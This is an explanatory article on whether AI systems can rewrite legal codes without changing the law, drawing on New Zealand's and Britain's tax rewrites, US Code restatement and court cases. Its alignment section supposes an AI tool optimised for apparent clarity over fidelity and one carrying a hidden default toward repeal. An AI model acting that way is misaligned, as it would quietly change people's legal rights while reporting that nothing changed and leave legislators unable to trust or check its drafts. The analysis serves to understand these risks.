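# Can AI systems rewrite legal codes while preserving legislative intent?

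## What would it mean to rewrite a law without changing it?

A nonsubstantive rewrite is a new legal text that a legislature enacts to replace an old one without intending to change the law. Lawyers also call it a restatement or a nonsubstantive revision. Legislatures ordered such rewrites long before computers, because laws pile up and after some decades even officials struggle to find the ones that bind them. Governments have begun to give parts of this work to large language models, AI systems that learn to read and write from large amounts of text, usually with the assurance that the law itself will not change.

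Legislatures pass statutes, which give government agencies the power to make more detailed rules called regulations. Both come out in order of date, and a single statute may deal with several unrelated subjects. To make the laws usable, governments arrange those in force by subject in a legal code. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of the US Code, which holds the permanent federal statutes, at roughly 33 million words. *A Mandatory $1 Coin Report?* (Ho, 2026) puts the total for all the country's legal codes at more than 3 billion words.

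An editor can compile statutes into a code without changing the law. The original statutes stay in force, and where the wording differs, the original prevails. For 27 of the US Code's titles, its main subject divisions, Congress enacted the code's own text, according to *Positive Law Codification*, a guide from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which prepares these bills. When Congress restates a title this way, it repeals the older statutes, so a lawyer who objects to the new wording can't appeal to an older text that is still in force.

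### What a rewriter does to a code

The work comes down to four operations, and the risk of changing the law by accident rises roughly in the order that follows.

Even deleting provisions that look dead can change the law. Chapter 24 of San Francisco's Administrative Code still sets out rules for a redevelopment agency, although California abolished all such agencies in 2012. The Federal Reserve must still send Congress a yearly report on the presidential $1 coin, which the Treasury stopped minting for circulation in 2011, and for more than a decade the Fed has used the report to ask Congress to end the requirement. Ho and colleagues count both as "code rot", which covers provisions that have lost their legal force and provisions that keep their force but no longer serve their purpose. The San Francisco chapter no longer binds anyone, but the reporting duty still binds the Fed, so repealing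 it would change the law, even if the change is welcome. Provisions that have lost their force can also regain it. Laws that courts have struck down usually remain on the books, and officials may be able to enforce them again if the courts reverse themselves, as happened with some old state abortion bans after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022.

Merging duplicates takes more judgment, because two provisions on the same point rarely match word for word. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) explains that judges commonly presume every word in a statute has some effect, and that they ask whether Congress meant something by using different language in different places. A drafter who merges two nearly identical notice requirements has decided that the difference between them meant nothing, and a court might have disagreed.

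Rewording any sentence carries the same danger. Past efforts to reform the federal criminal statutes replaced "one month" with "30 days" in one statute, which Ho and colleagues list among the trivial results of those efforts. The change is usually trivial, but a one-month period that starts on 1 February 2026 ends on 1 March, while a 30-day period ends on 3 March. This is a distinguishing case, a set of facts for which the two texts give different results.

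The fourth operation is formalization, which means translating a legal text into logic or program code that a computer can run. Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, does this inside its Legislative Drafting Office. The office's *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026) reports results that include a tool for displaying the logic of a provision and some ways to use AI. Formalization is the riskiest step because a program needs an answer, or at least a decision about whom to ask for one, where a human reader can leave a doubtful phrase unresolved until a case comes up. The damage is usually easier to contain, though, because the program rarely replaces the law. In the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* (2025), Anna Logie, who drafts legislation for Canada's Department of Justice, recommends treating such code as a supplement, like official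 guidance, and reading it alongside the statute.

### Faithful to what?

Lawyers have argued since the 1950s over the imaginary rule "No vehicles in the park." Suppose a city has this rule, a court has held that ambulances may enter anyway, and the city now wants a cleaner text that doesn't change the law.

A drafter who is faithful to the rule's words keeps all five. One who is faithful to its legal effect, meaning the outcomes it produces when officials and courts apply it to facts, adds an exception for ambulances, because the rule already works that way. One who is faithful to intent or purpose asks what the city council wanted to achieve. If the council wanted quiet, the new rule might well cover drones, which no court has ever considered under the old one. The three drafters would write different rules, and each could report in good faith that nothing had changed.

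Rearranging a law can change its effect even if the wording stays the same. Ho and colleagues point out that courts draw on a code's headings and arrangement. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court looked at a section's title and its place in the US Code to decide what "tangible object" meant. So a drafter who moves a section to another chapter without changing its text may still affect how a court decides a future case.

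Translators faced this problem before programmers did. In the review that contains the advice above, Logie assesses a 2025 doctoral thesis by Nicholas Godfrey of Queensland University of Technology, which applies three models of fidelity from the theory of legal translation to formalization. Under "Fidelity to Text", the coder reproduces the provision as literally as possible and ignores context and purpose. Under "Fidelity to Legal Instrument", the coder tries to capture the legal intent of the rule, using the ordinary methods of statutory interpretation and the binding part of relevant judgments, which takes legal training. Under "Fidelity to Function", the coder starts from the needs of the person who will use the program. A bank that wants to automate its compliance checks, for example, may need only some of the rules, plus some guidance that is not law. By "function", Godfrey therefore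 means the purpose of the new product, which can differ greatly from the purpose of the statute.

Godfrey also tested the models with seven law students who had some experience of legal coding. The students split into three groups, one for each model, and each student separately encoded the same part of Australia's Corporations Act 2001, which sets out when and how the financial regulator may issue a product intervention order. The part combines precise steps with discretionary powers, which let an official choose among lawful outcomes. The model students had learned affected how much they used outside materials, notes in the statute and redundant provisions. Students on the Legal Instrument model wrote more comments in their code to justify their choices. Seven people are too few to measure the size of these effects, but enough to show that coders with similar training will encode the same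 provisions differently when they are given different ideas of faithfulness.

Godfrey concludes that no model is best for everything. The literal model suits a drafter looking for gaps in a bill, the model based on legal intent suits an official encoding for general use, and the functional model suits automated compliance. Logie's main reservation is about rules with more than one reasonable reading and no case law to settle them. Governments usually pick one reading when they write guidance for the public, and Logie wonders whether coders could do the same. That seems tolerable for a supplement, since the statute is still there for anyone who disagrees, but an enacted rewrite replaces the statute.

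### The quarrel over legislative intent

Officials who order a rewrite tend to promise that it will respect what the legislature meant. Lawyers disagree about whether legislative intent exists and, if it does, what it is.

Purposivists and textualists are the two dominant schools of statutory interpretation in American courts, and the Congressional Research Service stresses how much they share. They agree that judges should carry out the legislature's will rather than their own, and that usually no one can know what the legislature actually intended about the precise dispute before the court. Both therefore construct an "objective" intent. Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve by passing the statute, while textualists ask what a reasonable speaker of English would convey by using its words.

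Purposivists argue that people legislate to solve problems, and that Congress states its aims in committee reports and similar records as well as in the text. They think a judge who ignores those records disregards good evidence. Textualists reply that many people shape a bill before it reaches a vote, and that an awkward phrase may have been needed to win someone's support. In their view, legislators voted on the words, so a judge who adjusts them to fit a purpose may undo that compromise. Textualism has become much more influential. Justice Elena Kagan said in 2015 that "we're all textualists now", but wrote in a 2022 dissent that the Supreme Court was textualist only when it suited the Court.

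Sceptics reject the search for legislative intent. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that Congress is a "they" and not an "it", so talk of its intent is close to a contradiction. Judge Learned Hand had earlier argued, more modestly, that legislators often had no intention about the case before the court because it had never occurred to them. Hand's point is hard to answer for drones in the park. Shepsle's is more open to dispute, since some philosophers hold that a group, such as a company, can have aims of its own.

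This disagreement matters when a rewriter reaches an awkward sentence. A purposivist can approve a smoother version that serves the same aim, but a textualist will want a reason to change the wording that legislators voted for. A thorough sceptic thinks there is no intent behind the text to preserve, so "preserving intent" can only be a loose name for preserving the words or their effect. All three can say how a case should come out, given a text and a set of facts. Legal effect is therefore the easiest target to define precisely, and the least bad candidate for a test.

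### Two definitions of "the same law"

Let T be the old text and T′ the new one. Let f be a full description of the facts of some case, and let O(T, f) be the outcome that a reader reaches by applying T to f under one fixed reading of T. The rewrite has *outcome equivalence* if

for all f, O(T, f) = O(T′, f).

"Fixed reading" is the weak spot. Many provisions support more than one reading, and somebody has to choose. So let D(T, f) be the set of all outcomes that a competent lawyer could defend under T on facts f. The rewrite has *equivalence of readings* if

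for all f, D(T, f) = D(T′, f).

The park rule shows how the two can differ. Suppose the parks department has always taken "vehicle" to mean a motor vehicle, and a well-meaning drafter changes the rule to "No motor vehicles in the park."

| Facts | Department's outcome, old text | Department's outcome, new text | Defensible outcomes, old text | Defensible outcomes, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
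| A family minivan | banned | banned | banned | banned |
| A bicycle | allowed | allowed | banned or allowed | allowed |
| A wartime truck on a pedestal, as a memorial | banned | banned | banned or allowed | banned or allowed |

Under the department's reading, the old and new rules produce the same outcomes, so the new rule has outcome equivalence. It lacks equivalence of readings, because the old text left open whether bicycles were allowed and the new text settles the question. Checking the new rule against every past decision of the department would not reveal this difference. It appears when a new director wants to keep bicycles out. Under the old rule the director could try, and a cyclist could challenge the ban in court, but the rewrite has moved that decision to the council.

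A rewrite can also go wrong by allowing more interpretations than the original. Manfred Kohler, a former European Commission official who has drafted a good deal of EU law, warns in the journal of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel that short laws mostly postpone the hard questions. Anyone who hopes for laws that are short, clear and complete at once, Kohler writes, "is probably chasing a phantom". Kohler's example is a one-sentence EU rule that businesses may sell only safe products. The rule doesn't specify which users the products must be safe for, under which uses, by which test, or at what probability of harm. A drafter who replaces several pages of product requirements with that sentence makes the law easier to read but gives lawyers many more outcomes they could defend.

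A text can meet either definition without meeting the other. An unaltered text has equivalence of readings with itself, but it fails outcome equivalence if one office reads it broadly and another reads it narrowly. Equivalence of readings also misses some changes, because it compares cases one at a time. Suppose an old code uses "vehicle" in both the rule on entry and the rule on overnight parking. A lawyer who argues for a broad meaning in one rule will find it hard to argue for a narrow meaning in the other. If the new code uses a different word in each rule, each case taken alone may have the same defensible outcomes as before, but the lawyer can now win both arguments.

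The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which Congress charged with restating federal law in line with its original purpose, says that in a restatement "the meaning and effect of the laws remain unchanged", but also that the process resolves inconsistent laws and clarifies ambiguities. Under these definitions, the Office can do both if "unchanged" means outcome equivalence under the accepted reading, but not if it means equivalence of readings, because clarifying an ambiguity removes a defensible outcome. The stricter standard is closer to the literal meaning of "change nothing", but it would forbid much of what people want from a simplification, and no one could list every defensible reading of a whole code.

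### Why this is an alignment problem

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the problem of getting a system to do what people want when their instructions capture only part of it. "Simplify this code and change nothing" is an example. The instruction doesn't specify which of the standards above "change nothing" refers to, whose reading of the law must be preserved, or what to do when simplicity and sameness conflict. An official can see in an afternoon that a draft is shorter and clearer. But if the draft loses a reading of the original, that may go unnoticed for decades, because by Kohler's estimate courts usually take that long to settle questions of interpretation. If a tool's makers tune it to please the people who try it out, they will get plenty of feedback on clarity and almost none on fidelity.

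The people behind the instruction may not want the same thing either. The legislature that passed the statute may have wanted a broad rule, or a vague one that rival parties could both vote for. The present government may want fewer rules. Ho and colleagues cite a press report that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, pitched the federal housing department a tool with "explicit instructions" to default to rescission, or repeal. That was open deregulation, but a similar default in a tool presented as tidying would settle every doubtful case in the same direction, across millions of words, without any single sentence looking wrong. The company that makes the tool also has its own aims, starting with satisfying its customers.

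People who rewrite federal law follow a loose written standard. The governing statute requires a restatement to conform to the "understood policy, intent, and purpose" of Congress in the original enactments, and also to remove ambiguities and contradictions. The statute doesn't say how to test whether a draft conforms, so the Office of the Law Revision Counsel consults agencies, congressional committees and specialists to find out which provisions are obsolete or ambiguous and to agree on how to handle them. It calls this process "inherently time consuming". In practice, a draft meets the standard when the people who know how the law works day to day have no remaining objections. Some mistakes still get through, and slides from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel (2026) list a follow-up bill to correct them as a regular stage after enactment.

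## How often have human rewriters changed the law by accident?

Follow-up bills show that expert rewriters make mistakes, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. New Zealand, which rewrote its income tax law in plain language between 1994 and 2007, has published something closer to a count. From 2004, anyone who thought the new text had changed the law by accident could make a submission. Inland Revenue's *Rewrite panel to be disestablished* (2014) reports that by June 2014 a panel of tax experts had completed 176 of these submissions and recommended a legislative correction in about 80 per cent of them. Another 500 minor amendments had also been agreed.

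### New Zealand's income tax rewrite

Parliament replaced the law in stages, according to Inland Revenue's *Introduction and summary of the act*, the tax department's commentary on the final statute. In 1994 it reordered and renumbered the old Act. It then rewrote the core provisions in 1996, the rules on income, deductions and timing in 2004, and everything else in 2007. The drafters had to preserve the law's effect, except for a few intended changes that they listed in a schedule to the new Act.

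The rewrite was done carefully. Sir Ivor Richardson, a former president of the Court of Appeal who chaired the Rewrite Advisory Panel until 2008, describes the checks in *Simplicity in Legislative Drafting and Rewriting Tax Legislation* (2012). The drafting team sent each finished segment to the panel, a small group from the accountants' institute, the law society, the Treasury and Inland Revenue. Specialists inside and outside the department reported on the drafts before the public saw them. A parliamentary committee then spent ten months on the bill that became the 2004 Act.

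That committee still expected accidents, and asked for experts to review any claim that the new text had changed the law. The Panel took on this work. It counted a change as unintended if the schedule of intended changes didn't list it and the new drafting gave what Inland Revenue's *Rewrite amendments* calls "a different legislative outcome" from the corresponding older provision.

### From complaint to correction

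Anyone could make a submission, including Inland Revenue. The Rewrite Advisory Panel's *Panel statement RAP 002* (2007) required the submitter to identify the new provision and its predecessor, interpret both, and give practical examples of the difference, which are in effect distinguishing cases. Inland Revenue's technical staff then researched both versions and wrote a report with a preferred solution, and the submitter had ten working days to comment on it. The Panel decided whether the law had changed and advised the minister.

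The government decided whether to restore the old outcome or keep the accidental one, and it could backdate a correction while protecting taxpayers who had relied on the faulty text. Until the government corrected it, a clear provision in the new Act applied even if it looked like a mistake. If the government kept a change that raised someone's tax, the taxpayer had to pay the extra, but without penalties if they had taken reasonable care and adopted a reasonable position under the old law.

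One error that the Panel confirmed changed the rules on banks. Under the 2004 Act, a company belonged to a bank's New Zealand banking group if it either was part of the bank's wider corporate group or had to consolidate its accounts, under accounting standards, with the bank or the bank's ultimate foreign parent. The 2007 Act required both conditions, so it excluded companies that were in the corporate group but had no duty to consolidate. Parliament restored the "or" in 2009.

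Inland Revenue's *Summary of unintended legislative change submissions* (2006) includes a submission about a comma. The rewrite added it after "roading", the last item in a list of works in a section on the taxation of land development. The submitter argued that, because of the comma, the listed works no longer had to be of a kind customary in major projects, so heavy spending on earthworks alone could now trigger the tax. The Panel rejected the submission, finding no unintended change. The summary doesn't include the Panel's reasons, but presumably its members thought a court would read the list as before.

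The Panel also rejected a submission about houses, but less firmly. The new text excluded "the land that has the dwelling house on it" from a tax on land sales. The submitter said that the old exclusion had clearly covered only the house, and asked whether the new one also covered the garden or the whole plot. The Panel saw no unintended change but recommended clearer wording. If the submitter was right about the old text, the rewrite kept outcome equivalence, at least as the Panel read it, but lost equivalence of readings. The Panel's definition of an error did not cover that loss.

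### What the 80 per cent measures

The 80 per cent is the share of completed submissions that led the Panel to recommend a correction, not the share of provisions that the rewriters got wrong. Submissions are not a random sample. Most people write one only if they have found a difference that matters to them, so a high success rate is expected. Taxpayers also have little reason to report mistakes that save them money, and Inland Revenue could report those only if it noticed them. Errors in rarely used sections may also have gone unnoticed and still be in the law.

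The figure may also overstate confirmed errors, because the Panel sometimes recommended an amendment without finding a change. Inland Revenue's *Rewrite Advisory Panel remedials* describes one such case, about dividends that a company recovers from its shareholders. The Panel found that readers could still reach the old outcome, but only through a transitional rule, and it recommended clearer drafting. Officials didn't always distinguish such clarifications from corrections of unintended changes. Inland Revenue's *Drafting issues*, a schedule of proposed repairs, describes an amendment to section HA 11(5) as correcting an unintended change that the Panel had identified. In its later commentary on the enacted amendment, the department reports that the Panel had found no unintended change there.

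A rough rate is still possible. Eighty per cent of 176 is about 140 recommended corrections. According to Richardson, the income tax legislation had 833 sections in 1993, just before the rewrite began, and the final Act has 2,855 pages. That gives about one recommended correction for every six of the old sections, or for every 20 pages of the new Act. Including the 500 minor amendments raises the rate to one for every four or five pages. These rates are crude because Parliament kept changing tax policy while the drafters worked, and one submission could involve several sections. The drafters also tried to limit each new section to a single concept, so the new Act probably has many more sections than the old legislation, and a rate per new section would be lower.

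The timing of the discoveries may matter more than the rate. Users had raised only 51 possible changes when Richardson briefed members of the parliamentary committee on the 2006 bill, the last big stage of the rewrite, so at least 125 of the 176 came later. Some errors survived a second round of drafting. Under the 1994 Act, the trustee of an employee share scheme couldn't use dividends from the scheme to repay an employee's share loan. The 2004 Act mistakenly put the prohibition on the employee instead. Parliament re-enacted the mistake in 2007, after all the checks on the second bill, and corrected it in 2009.

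This makes it hard to compare AI fairly with human rewriters, because New Zealand's error count comes from ten years of use by people with money at stake. If experts spent a month reviewing a statute redrafted by a language model and found fewer errors, the comparison would unfairly favour the model. New Zealand's count was also still incomplete when the Panel closed in December 2014. According to Inland Revenue's *Rewrite panel now disestablished* (2014), the department would continue to deal with unintended changes in its ordinary programme of repairs.

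### Britain's declared changes

The United Kingdom's Tax Law Rewrite Project began in 1996. Its staff came from the tax authority, private practice and the Parliamentary Counsel Office, whose lawyers draft government bills, according to the *Income Tax Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007). Officials initially expected the project to take about five years, but it ran until 2010. It produced seven Acts, which Richardson puts at more than 6,000 pages, but did not rewrite capital gains tax or inheritance tax. The project team alone cost about £3 million a year. Australia's government quietly dropped a similar project in 1998 with only a third of the law rewritten, leaving taxpayers to work with two Acts in different styles.

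Despite the promise of "no change", British drafters could make minor changes to clarify a provision, make it consistent with others or bring it into line with established practice, provided they declared them. Each Act's explanatory notes number and explain these changes. Change 1 in the notes to the *Income Tax (Trading and Other Income) Act 2005* removed the words "immediately derived from", which dated from 1907, from the test that decides which foreign income falls under the rules on trade profits. Change 1 in the *Income Tax Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* concerned certain stock dividends and released loans. On a strict reading the law taxed them at the higher rate, but in practice taxpayers paid the dividend upper rate. The drafters wrote the new law to match the practice rather than the old wording.

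A joint committee of Parliament examined the bills. Kenneth Clarke, who had announced the project as Chancellor of the Exchequer, chaired it from 2003 to 2009. When drafters declare their changes, a committee has specific changes to accept or reject, and the drafters don't have to pretend that an improvement is only stylistic. However, drafters can't declare changes they don't notice.

Readers may also miss declarations of intended changes. One New Zealand submission concerned a family trust that buys a rental property years before one of the children becomes a builder. Under the old law, a later sale was tax-free because nobody connected with the trust was in the building business when it bought the property. Under the new law, the relevant date was when building work on the property began, so the sale could be taxable. The submitter reported this change as an accident, but it was on the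 schedule of intended changes.

Ipsos MORI (2011), working for the tax authority, asked lawyers, accountants, trainers, tax officials and others in 35 in-depth interviews whether the rewrite had made British tax law easier to use. Most liked the new structure and simpler language, and thought newcomers to the profession would gain most. They did not think the law had become more accessible to the public, and everyone complained about its length. Before two of the Acts took effect, official assessments had forecast savings of £40 million to £100 million for one and £18 million to £72 million for the other. Most interviewees couldn't put a figure on any savings, and the general feeling was that there had been no significant ones.

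The interviews can't provide an error rate, but most interviewees thought the content of the law had stayed the same. The doubters were mainly lawyers and others who used the legislation heavily. Several objected to the use of "earnings" in place of "emoluments", an old word for pay with a strict legal meaning. They worried that court decisions on the old word might no longer settle what the new one covers. Another lawyer was in dispute with a tax inspector over "consideration", a technical term in contract law. The drafters had kept the word, but the plain English around it led to disagreement about whether it still had its technical meaning.

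Some professionals coped by reading both versions. One accountant said that "all of us" went back to the old legislation "to see what the rewritten legislation is meant to mean". This precaution is sensible, but it removes much of the benefit of a rewrite and will become harder as fewer people remember the old law.

### Restating the US Code

American caution about restatements goes back to 1874, when Congress restated federal law in 74 titles, called the Revised Statutes, and repealed the original laws. Slides from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel record "numerous errors" in the restatement. When the House of Representatives passed a new one in the early 1920s, the Senate refused to repeal the originals this time. The two chambers compromised in 1926 on the first US Code, a compilation that left the original laws in force. The chair of the House committee, Roy Fitzgerald, urged readers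 to report mistakes while the originals still prevailed, because that was "the time to search out errors and correct them". New Zealand also asked its taxpayers to report mistakes, but after the new text had become law.

The Office now restates one title at a time and prefers uncontroversial, or "quiet", areas of law. A codifier drafts the new title and revises it after informal comments. Once a House member introduces the bill, a formal comment period begins, and the Office then drafts an amendment to make corrections. If the Office has done its job, the bill is uncontroversial by the time of the vote. The House usually passes it under a fast-track procedure and the Senate by unanimous consent.

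The main checks on drafting are in the explanation that goes to Congress with each bill. A disposition table lists the old sections in order and records what happened to each, such as whether the bill restates it, repeals it as obsolete, or omits it without repealing it. Source credit tables trace each new section back to the old section and the public laws behind it, and revision notes underneath explain changes in wording. Much of this material later appears in the Code, where a lawyer can use it to trace a doubtful phrase.

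Both kinds of table are derivation tables. Together they expose old provisions that the drafter forgot, which have no destination, and new provisions that the drafter invented, which have no source. But a table that matches whole sections can hide a lost subsection, and no table shows that a correctly matched sentence has changed in meaning, so New Zealand's banking rule could have had a perfect entry. The Office depends on its revision notes and on commenters who know the field to catch changes in meaning.

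The Office's legal mandate, section 285b of title 2 of the US Code, requires a restatement to conform to Congress's original intent and to include amendments that remove "imperfections both of substance and of form". These requirements can conflict when the imperfection is one of substance. Suppose one old section gives an agency 30 days to file a report and another gives it 60. A restatement can't keep both, and whichever it keeps, somebody's legal position may change.

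One way to reconcile the two instructions is to assume that Congress can't have intended a contradiction, so removing one serves its intent. That works well for a misprint or a forgotten amendment, but badly for an ambiguity that legislators left in because they couldn't agree. Another way is to rely on the words "separately stated", which follow in the mandate and seem to refer to the amendments and corrections. If so, Congress wanted improvements set apart from the restatement, much as British drafters listed their minor changes. The revision notes come close to this, but they explain changes of wording, and the Office's position is that the meaning and effect of the law stay the same.

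The Office of the Law Revision Counsel has sent Congress follow-up bills for five titles. The number of these bills is a poor guide to accuracy, because they also add newly enacted laws and make other technical improvements. The subjects chosen are uncontroversial, which should make the work safer than rewriting a tax code, but it is still slow. Congress has enacted half of the titles so far, and they make up only about a quarter of the Code. Few people lobby for a restatement, though many have a stake in its details. While a bill waits, Congress keeps passing laws, so the Office has to keep updating its draft.

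### The slips that recur

New Zealand published its repairs in enough detail to show what goes wrong. In a schedule for the amending bill that Parliament passed in 2009, officials proposed about 115 minor repairs to things like cross-references, numbering and punctuation. They also proposed about 160 less clerical ones, some of which had nothing to do with the rewrite. The examples below come from that schedule, the two commentaries on amendments already mentioned and Inland Revenue's *Rewrite Advisory Panel amendments*.

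| What happened | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A power disappeared | The department could recover an overpaid family tax credit from the current year's instalments | It had no such power |
| A calculation went wrong | Extra pay counted once in working out the tax to withhold | Extra pay counted twice |
| A duty doubled | An employer who paid over staff tax once a month filed one form | The employer had to file on both the 5th and the 20th |
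| A liability spread | A company that had left a corporate group owed nothing if the group's past tax later went up | The company was still liable |
| A limit on timing disappeared | Directors could revoke a certain tax election only for the current year or later ones | They could revoke it for past years |

Besides the banking rule, officials had to correct two other errors involving small connecting words. One section failed to present two conditions as alternatives, and another had "and" where it needed "or". A British tax lawyer told Ipsos MORI of the same fear, that someone might have "stuck an 'and' instead of an 'or'". The New Zealand drafters also made mistakes in the formulas they used to help readers. One formula had 0.020 instead of 0.20, and others had missing or misplaced brackets.

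Making a law's vocabulary consistent risks changing its meaning. The rewritten New Zealand law used "tax year" in places where the old law had "income year", and the two terms have different definitions. The Panel rejected at least three submissions that this had changed the law, but it recommended a review of both terms throughout the Act.

Proofreading or software can catch a broken cross-reference. The errors in the table are harder to catch because each new rule makes sense by itself. To see that an employer should file one form, not two, a reader has to find the old rule and apply both rules to the same employer. The New Zealand drafters made the old rules easier to find. Beneath each section they printed a reference to its source in the 2004 Act and a list of its defined terms, as Inland Revenue's *Commentary on parts of the act* describes. A schedule at the back matched old provisions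 with new ones. Officials later had to correct some of the references and several entries in the schedule. People still had to apply both rules to the same facts, and in practice taxpayers and their advisers did much of this after the law was in force.

Officials may decide to keep an accidental change once people have relied on it. The 2004 Act let shareholders who also worked for their company set certain dividends against cheap loans from the company, which the 1994 Act had not allowed. The Panel concluded that nobody had intended this, but it thought the result fitted the policy behind the rule, so it asked officials to consider keeping it. The government then proposed adding the change to the schedules of intended changes in both Acts, with effect from the 2005–06 income year.

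## What do courts do when the new text differs from the old?

New Zealand set up a panel to repair accidental changes. Without such a panel, these changes tend to surface in lawsuits, because one side would win under the new text and the other under the old. By then the legislature has usually repealed the old text and promised that the new one did not change the law. American courts have sometimes enforced the change anyway.

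### One extra word

In 1851 Congress founded a home for disabled soldiers, which it later renamed the Soldiers' Home and funded largely with deductions from soldiers' wages. Charles Bowen, a private in the infantry from 1861 to 1864, contributed $4.57 from his wages. He later received a pension for a wound, and when he entered the Home in 1876 the government began sending the pension to the Home's treasurer. These payments came to $264.60 over almost 15 months, and Bowen sued to get the money back.

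The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bowen* (1879) depended on the word "such". An 1859 Act required "all pensioners" with a military wound or disability to surrender their pensions while they lived in the Soldiers' Home, so Bowen would have lost under that text. The Revised Statutes, the restatement that Congress enacted in 1874, combined this rule with an older one on admission. The first half of the new section admitted wounded pensioners to the Home even if they had never contributed to it. The second half began "but all such pensioners shall surrender their pensions". "Such" referred to the pensioners in the first half, so only those who had not contributed now had to give up their pensions. Bowen had contributed, so he could keep his.

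The government's lawyers argued that the revisers had meant only to collect the existing law. They cited a rule that New York judges had developed for an 1801 revision, under which new phrasing doesn't change settled law unless the legislature evidently meant it to. Bowen's lawyer replied that Congress had expressly repealed the earlier Acts.

Bowen won. Justice Miller conceded that the old law would have taken the pension, but held that when the new words are plain, judges can't look at the old ones "to see if Congress erred in that revision". If the section had been open to both readings, Miller added, the old law would have decided the case for the government.

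Miller also thought the new rule made sense, since men who had paid into the fund for years deserved its benefits without giving up a pension. The opinion doesn't settle whether a reviser added "such" on purpose. A drafter might add the word just to join two rules smoothly, and a mistake would be hard to recognise here because a reasonable Congress might have chosen the resulting rule.

### The presumption against substantive change

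People who restate federal law today rely on a rule much closer to the one the government's lawyers wanted. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Explanation of H.R. , to Enact Certain Laws Relating to the Environment*, a 2013 discussion draft with the bill number still blank, tells Congress that a restatement does not change existing law "unless Congress explicitly expresses the intent to do so". Lawyers call this the presumption against substantive change. The Office cites eight decisions in support, including the Supreme Court's in *Fourco Glass* (1957), *Tidewater Oil* (1972) and *Finley* (1989), but does not cite *Bowen*. It adds that earlier court decisions keep their full value as precedents after a restatement, which would address British lawyers' worry about losing the case law on "emoluments".

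In most cases the presumption and *Bowen* lead to the same result. If the new wording is unclear, a judge following either will turn to the old law and keep its meaning. They conflict when the new wording is plain and differs from the old, but nobody has announced a change. Miller's approach treats plain words as sufficient evidence of intent, while a strict version of the presumption also requires the legislature to announce the change elsewhere, such as in a note explaining the new section.

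A court can reconcile the new text with the old by reading the new text first and presuming the old meaning only if doubt remains. Judges don't always agree on what counts as doubt.

A judge who knows that "all pensioners" became "all such pensioners" may see an ambiguity that a reader of the new text alone would miss, so the result can depend on whether the judge reads the old text or the new one first.

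### A grocer's refund in Texas

Two Texas appellate courts considered the same change of wording and agreed that the new text was clear, but disagreed on whether to follow it. A business that buys taxable goods in Texas pays sales tax to the seller, who passes it on to the state. The old law let anyone who had paid sales tax "directly to the state" claim a refund of tax paid by mistake, which meant that only sellers could claim. A buyer had to recover the money from the seller or persuade the seller to sign over its claim.

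The Texas Legislature replaced this law in 1981 with a new Tax Code, prepared by its drafting agency, the Texas Legislative Council. Under the new section, "the person who paid the tax" could claim a refund. In the same Act, the Legislature repealed the old article and declared that it intended no substantive change. The Comptroller, who collects the state's taxes, kept refusing refunds to buyers under a regulation based on the old wording.

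Fleming Foods, a wholesale grocer, had paid its suppliers sales tax on packing materials that were exempt. The suppliers signed their refund claims over to Fleming, but the Comptroller rejected some as too late. Fleming then argued that it had never needed the suppliers' claims, because it was the person who had paid the tax. The trial court and the court of appeals both ruled for the state. The appeals judges thought the new wording clearly favoured Fleming but gave more weight to the section's history.

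In *Fleming Foods of Texas, Inc. v. Rylander* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court reversed the lower courts and let buyers claim refunds from the state in their own name. Justice Owen, writing for the court, accepted that this departed from the old law and that the Legislature had forbidden its drafters to change the law's meaning. But she held that a general statement of purpose could not override specific, unambiguous provisions. The Legislature had repealed the old article without directing that it should prevail in a conflict. Several other sections of the new Code also gave refund rights to a "person" or "taxpayer" in general, so the missing phrase did not look like an isolated slip.

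Owen still allowed courts to correct obvious typographical errors and absurd results, and to treat small changes as harmless. A year earlier the court had held that "six months preceding" meant the same as the older "six months immediately preceding". The refund section's new wording, however, could not be read to mean the same as the old.

*Fleming* required Owen to choose between two enacted texts, not between text and unwritten intent. Legislators had voted for the promise of no substantive change, and part of it was in the Tax Code itself. Preferring the specific provision is defensible, since a person who wants a refund will look up the section on refunds. But it gives the promise almost no effect, because judges now follow the new text whenever it is clear and would consult the old law in doubtful cases even without the promise.

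### The Legislature's reply

Legislators tried to reverse the decision in 2001. The Office of House Bill Analysis' *H.B. 2809 Bill Analysis* (2001) describes a bill that would have required courts to give a nonsubstantive revision the same meaning as the law it replaced, even if the new wording was unambiguous and could not be reconciled with the old. Courts would have treated any change without direct evidence of intent as a typographical error, making Owen's narrow exception the general rule.

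The bill also addressed an unintended effect of codification on government immunity. Texas has a general definition of "person" for all its codes, and it includes government bodies. Some appeals courts had concluded that when a code made a "person" liable, people could sue the government, which is normally immune. According to the Office of House Bill Analysis, those courts had not checked whether the government was liable before codification. A drafter can therefore change a law's effect by moving it, unaltered, to a place where a different definition applies.

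The bill passed almost unanimously, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it. Two years later the Legislature took a simpler approach and amended the refund section. Under the Texas Tax Code's *Section 111.104. Refunds* (2024), a claim may be filed "only by the person who directly paid the tax to this state", or by that person's attorney, assignee or other successor. The Senate Research Center's *S.B. 896 Bill Analysis* (2003), on a bill with the same wording, justified the change by citing "ambiguities" in the Code about who could seek a refund, although Owen had found the same provisions unambiguous.

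On Owen's reading, buyers had the right from 1 January 1982, when the new Code took effect, until 20 June 2003, although the Comptroller denied it for most of that time. The cost of the accident is hard to isolate. Keel (2003), in *Fiscal Note, 78th Legislative Regular Session*, estimated that the 2003 bill would bring the state $25 million in 2005, rising to $55 million in 2008, but those figures cover a package of changes to refunds.

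The amendment fixed one section but left the court's general rule in place. In 2009 legislators tried again after another decision on a recodified statute, *Entergy v. Summers*, angered some of them. S.B. 2038 would have required courts and agencies to ignore any change in a nonsubstantive revision unless they found "direct express evidence" that the Legislature intended it, according to the Senate Research Center's *S.B. 2038 Bill Analysis* (2009). The bill covered only revisions that the Texas Legislative Council had prepared and the Legislature had declared nonsubstantive. The House set aside its own version, HB 4126, and passed the Senate's 147 to 0, according to *My last post buried the lede. My apologies. Here’s another try* (2009), a post on the Texas Supreme Court blog SCOTXblog.

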